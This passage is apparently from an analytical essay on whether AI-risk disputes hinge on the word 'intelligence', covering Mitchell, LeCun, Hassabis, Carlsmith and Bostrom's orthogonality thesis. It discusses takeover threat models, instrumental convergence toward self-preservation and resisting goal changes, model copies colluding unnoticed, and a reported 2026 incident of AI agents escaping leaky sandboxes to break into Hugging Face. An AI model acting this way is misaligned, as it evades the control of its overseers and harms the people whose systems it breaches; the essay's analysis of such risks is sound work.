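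But Mitchell may also have been making a factual claim about how abilities develop together. Perhaps no machine could outmanoeuvre people in business, politics and war without understanding them, and a machine that understood them that well would not misread a simple request. On this view Russell's machine is impossible, or at least very unlikely, and Mitchell and Russell would still disagree if neither used the word "intelligence".

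A little evidence supports this reading. According to the Consortium's summary, she treated common sense as one part of intelligence. In Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of x* (2021), which appeared about two months after the debate, she said AI research should exchange more ideas with the study of living brains, and she discussed why AIs might need good parents. Someone who thinks a machine may need an upbringing probably expects skill and understanding to grow together, as they do in a child. This evidence is only suggestive, because she could think this is the best way to build AI and still accept that there are worse ways.

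To find out which she meant, someone could have asked her whether engineers could build a machine that could run companies and win wars but still did terrible damage by taking its instructions literally. If she said that was impossible, she would be making a claim about machines, and Russell would have to answer it with evidence. If she said it was possible but the machine wouldn't be intelligent, she would be granting him nearly everything he needs.

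We also need to apply the ban again, this time to Flint's description of Mitchell's meaning, because understanding what people want is different from being helpful. A con artist may understand a victim's wishes perfectly. If Mitchell meant understanding, a machine could have it and still be dangerous. If she meant helpfulness, an intelligent machine would be safe by definition, but we still wouldn't know whether engineers will manage to build one.

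Mitchell and Russell also disagreed about timing, which Flint's analysis leaves out. Mitchell said superintelligence was not a short-term existential risk because researchers were far from it, and that seventy years of work had shown AI to be much harder than expected. Russell said AI needed a new foundation, and that nobody knew how long that would take or "how long we have left". Mitchell also thought the risks to watch were surveillance and biased or untrustworthy systems. None of this depends on what "intelligent" means, so at most part of the debate was about the word.

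### The risk argument without the word

The same test applies to the four-step argument from the start. One version replaces "intelligence" with goal-achieving ability, and another replaces it with power, meaning how much a system can change the world around it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor propose splitting intelligence into capability and power because they think the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded the discussion (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

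| Original step | In terms of goal-achieving ability | In terms of power |
|---|---|---|
| People may build machines far more intelligent than themselves. | People may build machines far better than people at bringing about whatever outcomes they pursue. | People may build machines that come to have far more power than people do. |
| Intelligence gives power. | Whatever is far better at bringing about outcomes will usually get its way. | (No longer needed) |
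| The machines' goals may not be ours. | The machines may pursue outcomes that people do not want. | The machines may use their power for outcomes that people do not want. |
| People could then lose control. | People could then lose control. | People could then lose control. |

Wording the claim in terms of ability rules out the distracting reply that a machine with terrible goals, or one without consciousness, wouldn't be truly intelligent. Mitchell would have to object on factual grounds, by arguing that a machine won't gain the ability without the understanding.

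Its weakness is that "bringing about outcomes" can mean two things. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, much as Legg and Hutter did. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded the point and added that, by his definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

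Legg and Hutter's formula avoids this result because it puts every agent in the same environments, so Stalin would get no credit for having the Soviet state behind him. But then ability no longer gives power almost by definition. An agent that does better from an equal start may still lose to a less able one that starts with an army. If we count the army as part of ability, ability brings power automatically, but it becomes much harder to show that people will build machines with more ability than they have themselves. Someone who counts the army in one step of the argument but not the other makes both steps look easier than they are.

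Wording the dispute in terms of power draws attention to how a machine would gain that power. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people today are already "superintelligent" compared with their distant ancestors because of better tools and more knowledge, rather than a matching change in biology. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they later add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. People decide which accounts, money and machinery it can use. This suggests practical safeguards, such as audits, automatic cut-offs and giving a system no more access than its task requires.

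Patel separates the two ideas for a related reason. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and training a model to write excellent code does little to provide either. A reader replied that thousands of near-identical copies of a very capable model could cooperate with one another in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even notice. Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means, which is close to Tegmark's third route to catastrophe.

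However, the wording in terms of power assumes most of what it is supposed to show. If machines have far more power than people and use it in ways people don't want, people have already more or less lost control. Tegmark's main dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is over whether great ability would bring great power, and this version takes that for granted in its first step. It is also less useful as a warning, because researchers can test a model's abilities before anyone deploys it, but its power may become visible only after people have given it that power.

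It is better to keep both ideas and state the link between them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith does this in an argument that *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* quotes. His argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, engineering and persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also model the world accurately enough to predict how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The description never uses the word "intelligence", and readers can examine it task by task.

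Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with at least part of Carlsmith's claim. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. This disagreement is about more than the word, and experiments could settle much of it. They also write that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". Only "impossible" would answer Carlsmith, because it is a claim about what can exist, whereas "incoherent" criticizes the concept.

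In the dispute about forecasting, the phrase "human ability" should be banned along with "intelligence", because the two sides use it differently. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman, replied that there was no reason for human evolution on the African savannah to produce the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed their point, because they count tools, including AI, as part of human ability. Without the phrase, there are two separate questions, whether AI can beat a person with no tools and whether it can beat a trained team with computers. The two sides might well agree on the first.

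### Disputes over which concept to use

The test can make a dispute look more pointless than it is. Chalmers himself notes that words sometimes matter. Whether an act counts as torture may be a verbal question in a philosophy seminar, but in politics the answer changes how people regard the act, and the meaning of a word can decide a court case. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) call such disputes metalinguistic negotiations. Each speaker is pressing for a particular use of a word while appearing to argue about a thing, and may have good reasons to care which use is adopted.

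Mitchell's remark about what deserves to be called intelligent may have been a move of this kind. People hear "intelligent" as praise and may trust a machine that experts call intelligent, which is a reason not to use the word for machines that don't grasp what anyone wants. Russell could reply that people will underestimate a dangerous machine if experts say it isn't really intelligent. Both arguments are about how the word affects its audience, so a dictionary definition can't settle the disagreement.

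Chalmers advises asking what the concept is needed for in such cases. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly distinguishes analysing a concept that people already have from engineering one for a purpose. For instance, the everyday idea of chance is too loose for statisticians, so they use a precisely defined probability measure instead. Goal-achieving ability is the more useful concept for identifying machines that could take control from people, because a machine with no common sense about errands might still be able to do so. Mitchell's concept is better for deciding which machine should look after an elderly parent. Speakers can use a different concept for each purpose, provided they say which one they are using.

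Some disagreements about purpose would remain even if researchers agreed on what "intelligence" means. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) suggests that rival definitions may be answers to different questions "posed in the same word". But it also describes an underlying conflict of values between engineers who want a high-performance tool and scientists who want to understand and recreate the human mind. The two groups could still compete for the same research money.

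The philosopher Tim Crane goes further and doubts that intelligence has a hidden nature. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), he says that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational", which people use to judge how well someone thinks or acts. Someone who is poor at mathematics may be very good at understanding other people, which is also a kind of intelligence. Treating IQ tests as the measure of intelligence just means choosing a narrow definition. Crane concludes that no single scale could rank people, machines and animals, and that there is therefore no such thing as superintelligence or the singularity.

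The interview's theme is that arguments about intelligence hide other arguments worth having. In the 2021 debate, these were about how soon machines could outmanoeuvre people, whether machines would understand people, and which harms deserve attention first. Crane's conclusion about superintelligence is less secure. He accepts that there are real questions about what people's cognitive capacities are, and machines can be compared with people on those capacities one at a time. Good's argument requires a machine that is better at designing machines, and Carlsmith's requires one that is better at certain tasks that bring power, so neither depends on a scale of intelligence. Crane's objection does work against the common assumption that a machine would be so intelligent that it could surely talk anyone into anything. Without such a scale, skill at physics doesn't guarantee skill at persuasion,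 so anyone who predicts a superhumanly persuasive machine has to give separate reasons for expecting it.

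## LeCun and Hassabis on whether human intelligence is general

On a podcast in December 2025, LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". He said that people use it to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

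LeCun's main example was chess, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said people "suck" at it because good play means searching a huge tree of possible moves, and the brain doesn't have enough memory for that. Hassabis answered that it's amazing people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but said that in theory a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

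LeCun and Hassabis disagree about whether people have general intelligence. Part of their dispute is factual, but they describe human intelligence in much the same way and mostly disagree about whether to call it "general".

### The chess argument

Two months later LeCun and three co-authors made the case at length, in the same paper that maps the rival definitions of AGI. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, defend five positions:

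1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful sense.
2. An AI doesn't have to be general to be extremely useful.
3. Neither companies nor universities agree on what AGI means.
4. The existing definitions are not good enough.
5. Researchers should aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI) instead. Promising routes to it are world models and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from raw data by predicting some parts of it from others.

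The second and third are hard to dispute. The first matters most, because much of the case against existing definitions depends on it.

People call human intelligence general for two reasons, according to Goldfeder and colleagues. An ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. People can also specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. Against the first reason, they object that an ordinary adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. Against the second, they argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun makes the same point with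 the example of a $30 gadget that can beat its owner.

The chess example mixes up how many tasks people can learn with how well they can do each one. Carlsen learned a game that none of his distant ancestors needed, and became better at it than anyone else. The program that beats him is evidence that people's ability at chess is limited, but not that they can learn only a few things. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that learning a task badly shouldn't count, and they do say that people cannot adapt to many tasks "at a high level". But if the best computer sets that level, people become less general whenever somebody builds a better one, even though people haven't changed.

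### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun also has a mathematical argument, based on the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version of it in 1997. The theorem is roughly that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

A small example shows why. Suppose mushrooms differ only in whether they are red, spotted or tall, which makes eight kinds. There are 2^8 = 256 possible rules for labelling every kind poisonous or safe. A learner has seen six kinds, of which all the red ones were poisonous and all the others safe, and must guess the remaining two. Four of the 256 rules fit what the learner has seen, one for each way of labelling the last two kinds. If all the rules were equally likely to begin with, these four still are, and for each unseen kind two of them give "poisonous" and two give "safe". Guessing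 that an unseen red kind is poisonous would therefore work no better than guessing that it is safe.

Anyone who has picked mushrooms will find this odd. It comes from treating all 256 rules as equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that this amounts to assuming that the examples a learner has seen are no evidence about the ones it hasn't.

### Counting the possible rules

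In an older interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, LeCun made a related argument based on counting. An optic nerve has about a million fibres, so if each is either on or off, the nerve sends the brain a pattern of about a million bits. LeCun asked how many yes-or-no rules there are for sorting such patterns, and how many of those rules the visual part of the brain could compute.

n bits can form 2^n patterns. A rule assigns a yes or a no to each pattern, so there are 2^(2^n) rules. Most have no regularity, so the only way to store one is to list its answers, which takes one bit per pattern.

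| Bits in the pattern | Possible patterns | Possible rules | Memory to store one arbitrary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 8 bits |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 | 1,024 bits |
| 49 | about 5.6 × 10^14 | 2^(5.6 × 10^14) | about 5.6 × 10^14 bits |
| 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | 2^(1.8 × 10^19) | about 1.8 × 10^19 bits |

Suppose a brain can store 10^15 bits, a figure chosen only for illustration. A seven-by-seven grid of black or white squares is a pattern of 49 bits, and storing one arbitrary rule for sorting such grids would take more than half of that memory. Such a rule for 50-bit patterns would not quite fit. One for a chessboard-sized grid, with 64 squares, would fill more than 18,000 such brains.

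The interview transcript gives the number of rules for a million fibres as 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of patterns. The number of rules is 2^(2^1,000,000), so LeCun was right that a brain could compute only a tiny fraction of them.

The same limit applies to every finite learner. A machine with a million times as much memory would reach it at about 70 bits instead of 50. If failing to learn arbitrary rules makes people specialised, it makes every possible computer specialised too, including any superintelligence.

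### Arbitrary rules and real problems

Hardly anyone would want to learn an arbitrary rule. The only way to explain one is to read out the whole list of answers, which for the seven-by-seven grid would take about 18 million years at one answer per second. By contrast, a child can learn the rule "say yes if there are more black squares than white" from that one sentence, and the rule works just as well for a grid of a million squares. Recognising a face takes a far longer program, but still a tiny one compared with a list of 2^1,000,000 answers.

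Most real problems are of this second kind, because the world has a lot of regularity. Things that look alike often behave alike, and neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar colours. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which Hutter co-wrote, calls it "misguided" to assume that random data are as likely as orderly data, and argues that a learner with a general preference for simple explanations can do well in a world as structured as ours. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes a similar case for neural networks, whose built-in biases suit the structure that real problems share. So the theorem, though true, sets no useful limit on how many real problems one system could learn to solve.

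LeCun's answer, from the interview, is that we can't imagine tasks beyond our comprehension, so we naturally think we can handle everything that matters. In his example, people describe a gas by its pressure and temperature and treat the motion of its molecules as mere heat, but that motion might have a strong structure that we aren't wired to perceive. An unknown structure is weak evidence for his view, though.

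LeCun gave a better example in the same interview, a hypothetical operation in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. The eye would still send the same information, but neighbouring points in the scene would now reach distant parts of the visual cortex, where cells connect mainly to nearby cells. LeCun predicted that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Unlike an arbitrary rule, the scrambled scene is full of structure, and a list of where each fibre belongs would take only about two megabytes. If the prediction is right, human vision depends on receiving its input in one particular form.

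Even so, a scientist with a computer could probably unscramble the signal by checking which fibres tend to be active together, and so work out a pattern that people could never learn to see. Whether human intelligence counts as general then depends on whether the word covers only what a brain does unaided or also what people achieve by reasoning and building tools.

### What a brain could learn in theory

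Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They use "universal intelligence" in Legg and Hutter's sense, and interpret Hassabis's "general intelligence" as the ability to adapt to any computable task, given enough time and resources. They think people have neither kind of intelligence.

Hassabis based his claim on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. He called brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that this is "far from an obvious fact" about brains. They add that even if it were true, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

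The answer depends partly on what counts as the brain's memory. A patient clerk with a pencil and endless paper can follow any program one step at a time, and Turing modeled his machine on such a person. If the paper counts, Hassabis's claim is well supported for what people can *compute*. It is harder to defend for what they can learn, because the clerk would have to find the right program instead of receiving it. Without the paper, the claim is about an imaginary brain with unlimited storage, and it is hard to say how such a brain would work or whether it would still be human.

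Being able to compute anything in theory is also a poor sign of intelligence. A home computer from the 1980s could do this with unlimited memory and time, but nobody would call it intelligent. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is more persuasive because it concerns what people have done with the brains they have.

### The dispute without the word "general"

With the word "general" banned, as in Chalmers's test, the positions come out like this:

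| Claim | LeCun and his co-authors | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| A finite system has to specialise to some degree. | Accept | Accepts |
| People can learn a remarkable range of the tasks that matter to them. | Accept | Accepts |
| Computers can play chess better than any person. | Accept | Accepts |
| With unlimited time, memory and data, a human brain could learn anything computable. | Doubt | Accepts |

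Only the last row contains a factual disagreement, and it concerns a situation that will never arise. LeCun and Hassabis agree about what real brains do under real limits, but disagree about whether to call it general. Hassabis has elsewhere defined AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", so he uses "general" to mean having the breadth of human abilities. LeCun uses it to mean something close to unlimited breadth, which no finite system could have. He more or less acknowledged that the dispute was about wording when he told Manyika that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with".

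The two camps also have more important factual disagreements, but these don't depend on the word either. On the December podcast, LeCun called people who predict AGI within a year or two "completely delusional" and said that language models would not get there. The same month, Shane Legg of DeepMind said that a "minimal AGI", meaning AI agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. They could still argue about that date if they both used the term "human-level AI" instead.

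### Rejecting definitions because of one word

Goldfeder and colleagues apply three criteria to existing definitions of AGI. The goal a definition sets must be feasible, at least in theory. The definition must be internally consistent, so that anything that meets it really is general. It must also provide a clear way to measure progress.

They list seven failures, four of them for inconsistency. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition fails because it uses a well-educated adult as the standard, and human cognition is not general. Hassabis's fails because it covers only cognitive tasks that people can do. Chollet's fails because he describes human intelligence as general "in a limited sense", which they regard as a contradiction. The fourth, OpenAI's definition based on economically valuable work, fails because it covers only some tasks. They credit that definition to Morris and colleagues, but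 also list it separately under OpenAI's name, where it fails because nobody could assess it.

The complaint in these four cases is almost entirely about the label. If Hendrycks and colleagues had called their target "human-range AI", it would include the same machines and GPT-5 would still score 57, but the inconsistency would be gone. Chollet's case is even clearer, because Goldfeder and colleagues say their own definition is closest to his. Besides refusing to call it general, they differ from him in not wanting to use people as the benchmark, which is a real disagreement about how to do research.

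The objection about feasibility is about more than words, but it fails against Legg and Hutter's formula, one of its targets. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with finite energy can't spread it over infinitely many tasks, because each task would get next to nothing. The formula does cover infinitely many environments, but its weights shrink as the environments become more complex, so an agent could ignore all but a finite number of them and lose very little of its score. The formula also gives any agent a score, rather than setting a target that someone has to reach.

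Goldfeder and colleagues expected some readers to object that this is only semantics. They reply that semantics are extremely important when a field is defining its end goal, because a wrong idea of generality hides how researchers could reach that goal and can make it too narrow. If researchers believe that human intelligence is general, they may settle for imitating people and neglect useful tasks that people can't do.

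This is a fair reason to choose a better name, since a field's stated goal affects what researchers build and which tests they write, but it doesn't make the rejected definitions incoherent. A peanut isn't a nut, but a shopkeeper still knows which products to label as peanuts. Goldfeder and colleagues also offer little evidence that the word "general" led researchers to aim at human abilities. Researchers may have chosen that aim because humans are the most capable example they have.

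A similar exchange took place under *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, a sceptic's online post. A commenter asked the author to stop using the word "intelligence" and name a specific capability that machines would need for a takeover and might well gain within 500 years, but had no chance of gaining by 2043. The author replied, correctly, that there is nothing insubstantial about semantics, but did not name a capability.

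### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

The proposed replacement, SAI, is an AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. Goldfeder and colleagues measure SAI by how fast a system learns new skills and tasks. They prefer this to a checklist of abilities because the list of possible skills would be endless.

Speed is easy to measure for a single task, but to measure SAI, a tester also has to decide which tasks count as useful, and Goldfeder and colleagues explicitly leave usefulness for others to define. The tester also has to choose a standard to reach, because one system may learn the basics quickly and then stop improving, while another starts slowly and becomes an expert. Finally, the tester has to choose whether to measure time in hours or in number of examples. Until somebody settles these points, SAI is about as hard to assess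 as the definitions it is meant to replace.

Measuring speed also leaves out the knowledge a system had before it started, which Chollet included. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 would therefore count in full, whatever the model had learned in training. That is awkward for LeCun, who has a low opinion of LLMs, although he and his co-authors don't tie SAI to any particular design.

Their practical argument for specialisation doesn't depend on how anyone defines "general". They think the same AI shouldn't fold both proteins and laundry, because a system that does both will probably do each less well than a specialist. Their best example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made large gains by focusing on that task. They also point out that training a system on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them, although it can help when the tasks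 have something in common.

However, they allow an exception for a system that develops specialised parts inside itself. Some large models already work this way, sending each query to the parts best suited to it. A single model that excelled at both proteins and laundry would then count as a success for specialisation, so it is hard to see what result would prove the claim wrong. The exception also matters for safety, because one system would have all those abilities, however it was arranged internally.

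### Dangerous without being general

The argument that AI could take control from people requires machines that are better than people at the things that give power, such as the tasks on Carlsmith's list. It doesn't require a machine that can learn every computable task, so it could hold even if general intelligence in that sense is impossible. A machine could excel at every task on the list and still be hopeless at arbitrary rules about black and white squares. People came to dominate other animals with what LeCun calls specialised brains.

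LeCun expects machines to become that capable. He told Manyika that there is "no question in my mind" that they will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. SAI is even more ambitious, because it means being able to learn to beat people at *any* task they can do, including everything on Carlsmith's list. So LeCun's objection to the term AGI gives him no reason to reject the first step of the risk argument, and he doesn't reject it.

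His reasons for not worrying are different. He thinks intelligence doesn't make a system want to dominate, and he told Manyika that people will still be the boss even of AI systems better than them at scientific research. He compared this to supervising a PhD student, though he noted that a student is supposed to become independent eventually.

An AI system doesn't need general intelligence to cause harm, as an incident from July 2026 shows. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing the attack. To do this, they needed only to be good at breaking into computers. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done what they were asked to do, and blamed the "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain them. He considers such incidents entirely preventable. Whether he is right depends on how well people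 can contain capable systems, not on whether their intelligence is general.

The nature of general intelligence matters to some versions of the risk argument. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* treats it as something a system either has or lacks. On this view, no machine can be a genius engineer without also being a genius schemer. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't refute this, because the claim is that these abilities come together in practice, not that a machine could solve every possible problem. LeCun's case for specialists would count against it if engineers could build a brilliant protein designer with no talent for deceiving people. They would also have to keep that system separate from other specialists, and Goldfeder and colleagues expect developers to combine specialists into larger systems when a job calls for it.

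## Mitchell on whether a very intelligent machine could have harmful goals

Mitchell objects mainly to the third step of the risk argument, that a very capable machine's goals may not be ours. In people, intelligence comes with emotions, a body and a life among other people. She doubts that anyone could build a machine with the intelligence but without the rest, and thinks greater intelligence brings better insight into what others intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the opposing view that almost any level of ability to achieve goals can go with almost any final goal.

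One version of Mitchell's objection is only about what the word "intelligence" means. The more interesting versions are claims about how minds work, and recent tests of AI models are relevant to one of them.

### Intelligence as a bundle of abilities

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes four mistakes that make AI researchers overconfident. They treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. They assume that whatever is easy for people will be easy for machines. They describe programs with words like "read" and "understand", which can mislead even experts. And they assume that intelligence is all in the brain.

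The last of these is the basis of her objection. According to a workshop report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she argues that intelligence is hard to understand without considering the body and surroundings that the brain works in. She isn't claiming that some extra ingredient outside the brain makes people intelligent. She cites evidence that the brain's systems for thinking have rich links to its systems for sensing and moving, and that many abstract concepts draw on bodily experience, as when people speak of a warm welcome or a heavy responsibility. She also describes a related idea, that the emotions and biases people usually see as obstacles to clear thinking help make intelligence possible.

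In her *Science* article *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) extends the argument from the body to society. She writes that most cognitive scientists would reject the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that someone could turn up or down. They see it as a mixture of general and specialised abilities, most of them suited to a particular way of life. Understanding other people, working with them and learning from them probably matter more to a person's success than individual "optimization power". Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, gives every agent one score.

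Mitchell adds that a person's goals come from innate needs combined with the same social and cultural environment that supports the person's intelligence. So she wouldn't expect someone's intelligence to grow while their goals stayed fixed.

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she applied this account to LLMs. She writes that people are curious, act on the world to learn about it, and mostly have "a profound caring about the consequences of our actions". An LLM has no body, no sense of self and no desires of its own. She criticises the belief that a pure, rational intelligence can be separated from bodies, emotions and caring. But she is less certain about the body's role in intelligence than about society's. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, an interview with Riley (2026), she called herself "agnostic" on whether intelligence requires a body, though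 she thinks having one makes learning more efficient.

### Bostrom's thesis and the paperclip machine

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a step towards something else. His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent could exist at more or less any point on the graph. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, so moving along one axis doesn't move an agent along the other.

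He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis depends on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", which leaves out wisdom, decency and any sense of what is worth wanting. He illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning his life around this preference, and so very intelligent in the narrow sense.

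Bostrom also draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything about human wishes without acquiring any desire to fulfil them. Bostrom's thesis could still be true even if Hume was wrong. For instance, the machine's beliefs might give it some motivation to fulfil those wishes, but a stronger desire might override it.

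His best-known example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the version from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Mitchell retells in Science, the machine gains control of all the Earth's resources and turns everything into paperclips. It takes control because doing so is useful for making paperclips, not because it hates anyone.

Agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and preventing changes to their final goals. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. It is why an agent whose final goal has nothing to do with people could still be dangerous to them.

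Mitchell quotes the philosopher Katja Grace, who calls the idea of taking over the universe as an intermediate step "entirely laughable for almost any human goal", and asks why an AI's goals should be different. One answer is that most human goals have a natural limit. Someone who wants a good dinner is satisfied after eating one, but a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible can always use more metal. Grace's question does show, though, that the danger depends on the kind of goal a machine has, and we can't estimate from the orthogonality thesis how many machines will have goals without limits.

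### Knowing and caring in a small example

Suppose a machine that runs a paperclip factory has three plans to choose from, and correctly predicts the results of each.

| Plan | Paperclips | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 1,000 | 0 |
| Add a night shift | 1,800 | 0 |
| Strip the local town of its metal | 5,000 | 400 |

Suppose also that it gives each plan a score:

score = paperclips − w × people harmed

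Here w is the number of paperclips the machine would give up to avoid harming one person. If w is 0, stripping the town scores 5,000, the higher score, so the machine strips the town. If w is 100, stripping the town scores 5,000 − 40,000 = −35,000, so the machine adds a night shift instead. The two plans score the same when w is 8.

In this example, knowing means getting the last column right, and caring means having a high enough w. Neither requires the machine to feel anything. A more intelligent machine, in Bostrom's sense, will predict the harm more accurately, but that doesn't change w.

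A machine with a w of 100 would also strip the town if it wrongly predicted that nobody would be harmed. Someone who saw only the ruined town couldn't tell whether the machine had been ignorant or indifferent. They could find out by correcting its prediction and seeing whether it chose a different plan.

The example shows that the orthogonality thesis makes sense, but not that anyone could build a very capable mind with a separate number for caring. Mitchell thinks Bostrom and Russell take this separation for granted. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any goal one likes. Elsewhere in the paper, though, he makes the practical claim that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting grains of sand than one with human-like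 values. That claim needs evidence about how engineers build AI, which the graph doesn't provide.

### The steps of Mitchell's objection

Mitchell doesn't set out her objection as a numbered argument, but it can be reconstructed from the 2021 and 2024 articles:

1. To take control from people, a machine would need intelligence at least as broad and flexible as theirs.
2. Intelligence of that kind is a closely connected system that includes emotions, social understanding and common sense.
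3. The machine would therefore understand what people intend and how its actions would affect them.
4. A machine that understood these things would change its actions to take account of people's wishes.
5. So it would not destroy the world to make paperclips.

Her own conclusion is more cautious. She writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports separating "pure rationality" from emotions and cultural biases, and that it's "not at all clear that these attributes can be separated". She is arguing that Bostrom and Russell haven't made their case, which is easier to defend than arguing that they are wrong.

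The first premise is doubtful because a machine might need to excel only at the tasks that bring power, such as those on Carlsmith's list. The third premise is more plausible, and it works well against Mitchell's version of the paperclip story, in which people forget to say in their instructions that they don't want the Earth destroyed. She also quotes Bengio's example, in which people ask an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus that kills much of the population, because they hadn't made clear what counted as harm. A machine with any real understanding of people would know what they had meant.

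But a machine can understand an instruction perfectly and still pursue something else. Bostrom's thesis is about the goal a machine has, which may not be the one its makers intended. A machine with an unintended goal wouldn't be misunderstanding what people want, so a better understanding of people wouldn't correct it.

The argument then depends on the fourth premise. Mitchell writes that greater intelligence lets us see other people's intentions and the likely effects of our own actions, "and to modify those actions accordingly". But con artists also use this ability, at their victims' expense.

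### Three things the objection could mean

The step from understanding people to acting on their wishes could rest on any of three claims.

| What the claim is about | The claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The word | A machine that ignores what people want doesn't deserve to be called intelligent. | Nothing that a machine does |
| Motivation | Any system that understands what people want will act on it. | One system that understands but doesn't act on it |
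| Development | In human-like minds, understanding people and caring about them develop together. | Human-like minds in which the two often develop separately |

Flint thought that in her 2021 debate with Russell, Mitchell was mainly making a point about the word "intelligence". Bostrom can accept that point without weakening his argument. He writes that questions about whether a system is truly rational or moral "should not blind us" to the possibility of one that fails those standards and is very powerful anyway. But Mitchell probably means more than this in her articles, because she cites evidence from neuroscience, which would be irrelevant if she were only concerned with what to call the machine.

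Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sided with Tegmark and Bengio in the 2023 debate, has a good reply to the claim about motivation. He points out that "common sense" covers both facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and norms, such as that it's bad to murder a friend and take his things. Some high-functioning sociopaths understand both but aren't motivated by the norms. Byrnes expects AI to turn out the same way unless researchers make a specific effort to prevent it and find new technical ideas.

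If he is right about sociopaths, they are a counterexample to the claim that *any* system that understands people will act on what those people want. Mitchell could say instead that understanding *usually* leads to caring. That may well be true of people, but it allows for exceptions, and the paperclip machine is meant to be one.

This reply is weaker against the claim about development, because sociopaths are a small minority. Most children learn what other people want while living with and depending on them, and the same experience may teach children to care. If one environment shapes both a person's intelligence and their goals, as Mitchell says, the two won't vary freely in people. Bostrom could agree, since he describes human minds as a small, tight cluster within a much larger space of possible minds, and his thesis is about the whole space. He and Mitchell disagree about whether a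 very capable machine would have to be close to the human cluster.

Mitchell's account of LLMs weakens her objection. She writes that human development is entirely unlike the way companies train LLMs. If people learn to care by growing up among other people, there is especially little reason to expect a machine that became capable in some other way to care. Her objection would still work if machines could become dangerously capable only by growing up among people, but that is a much bolder claim.

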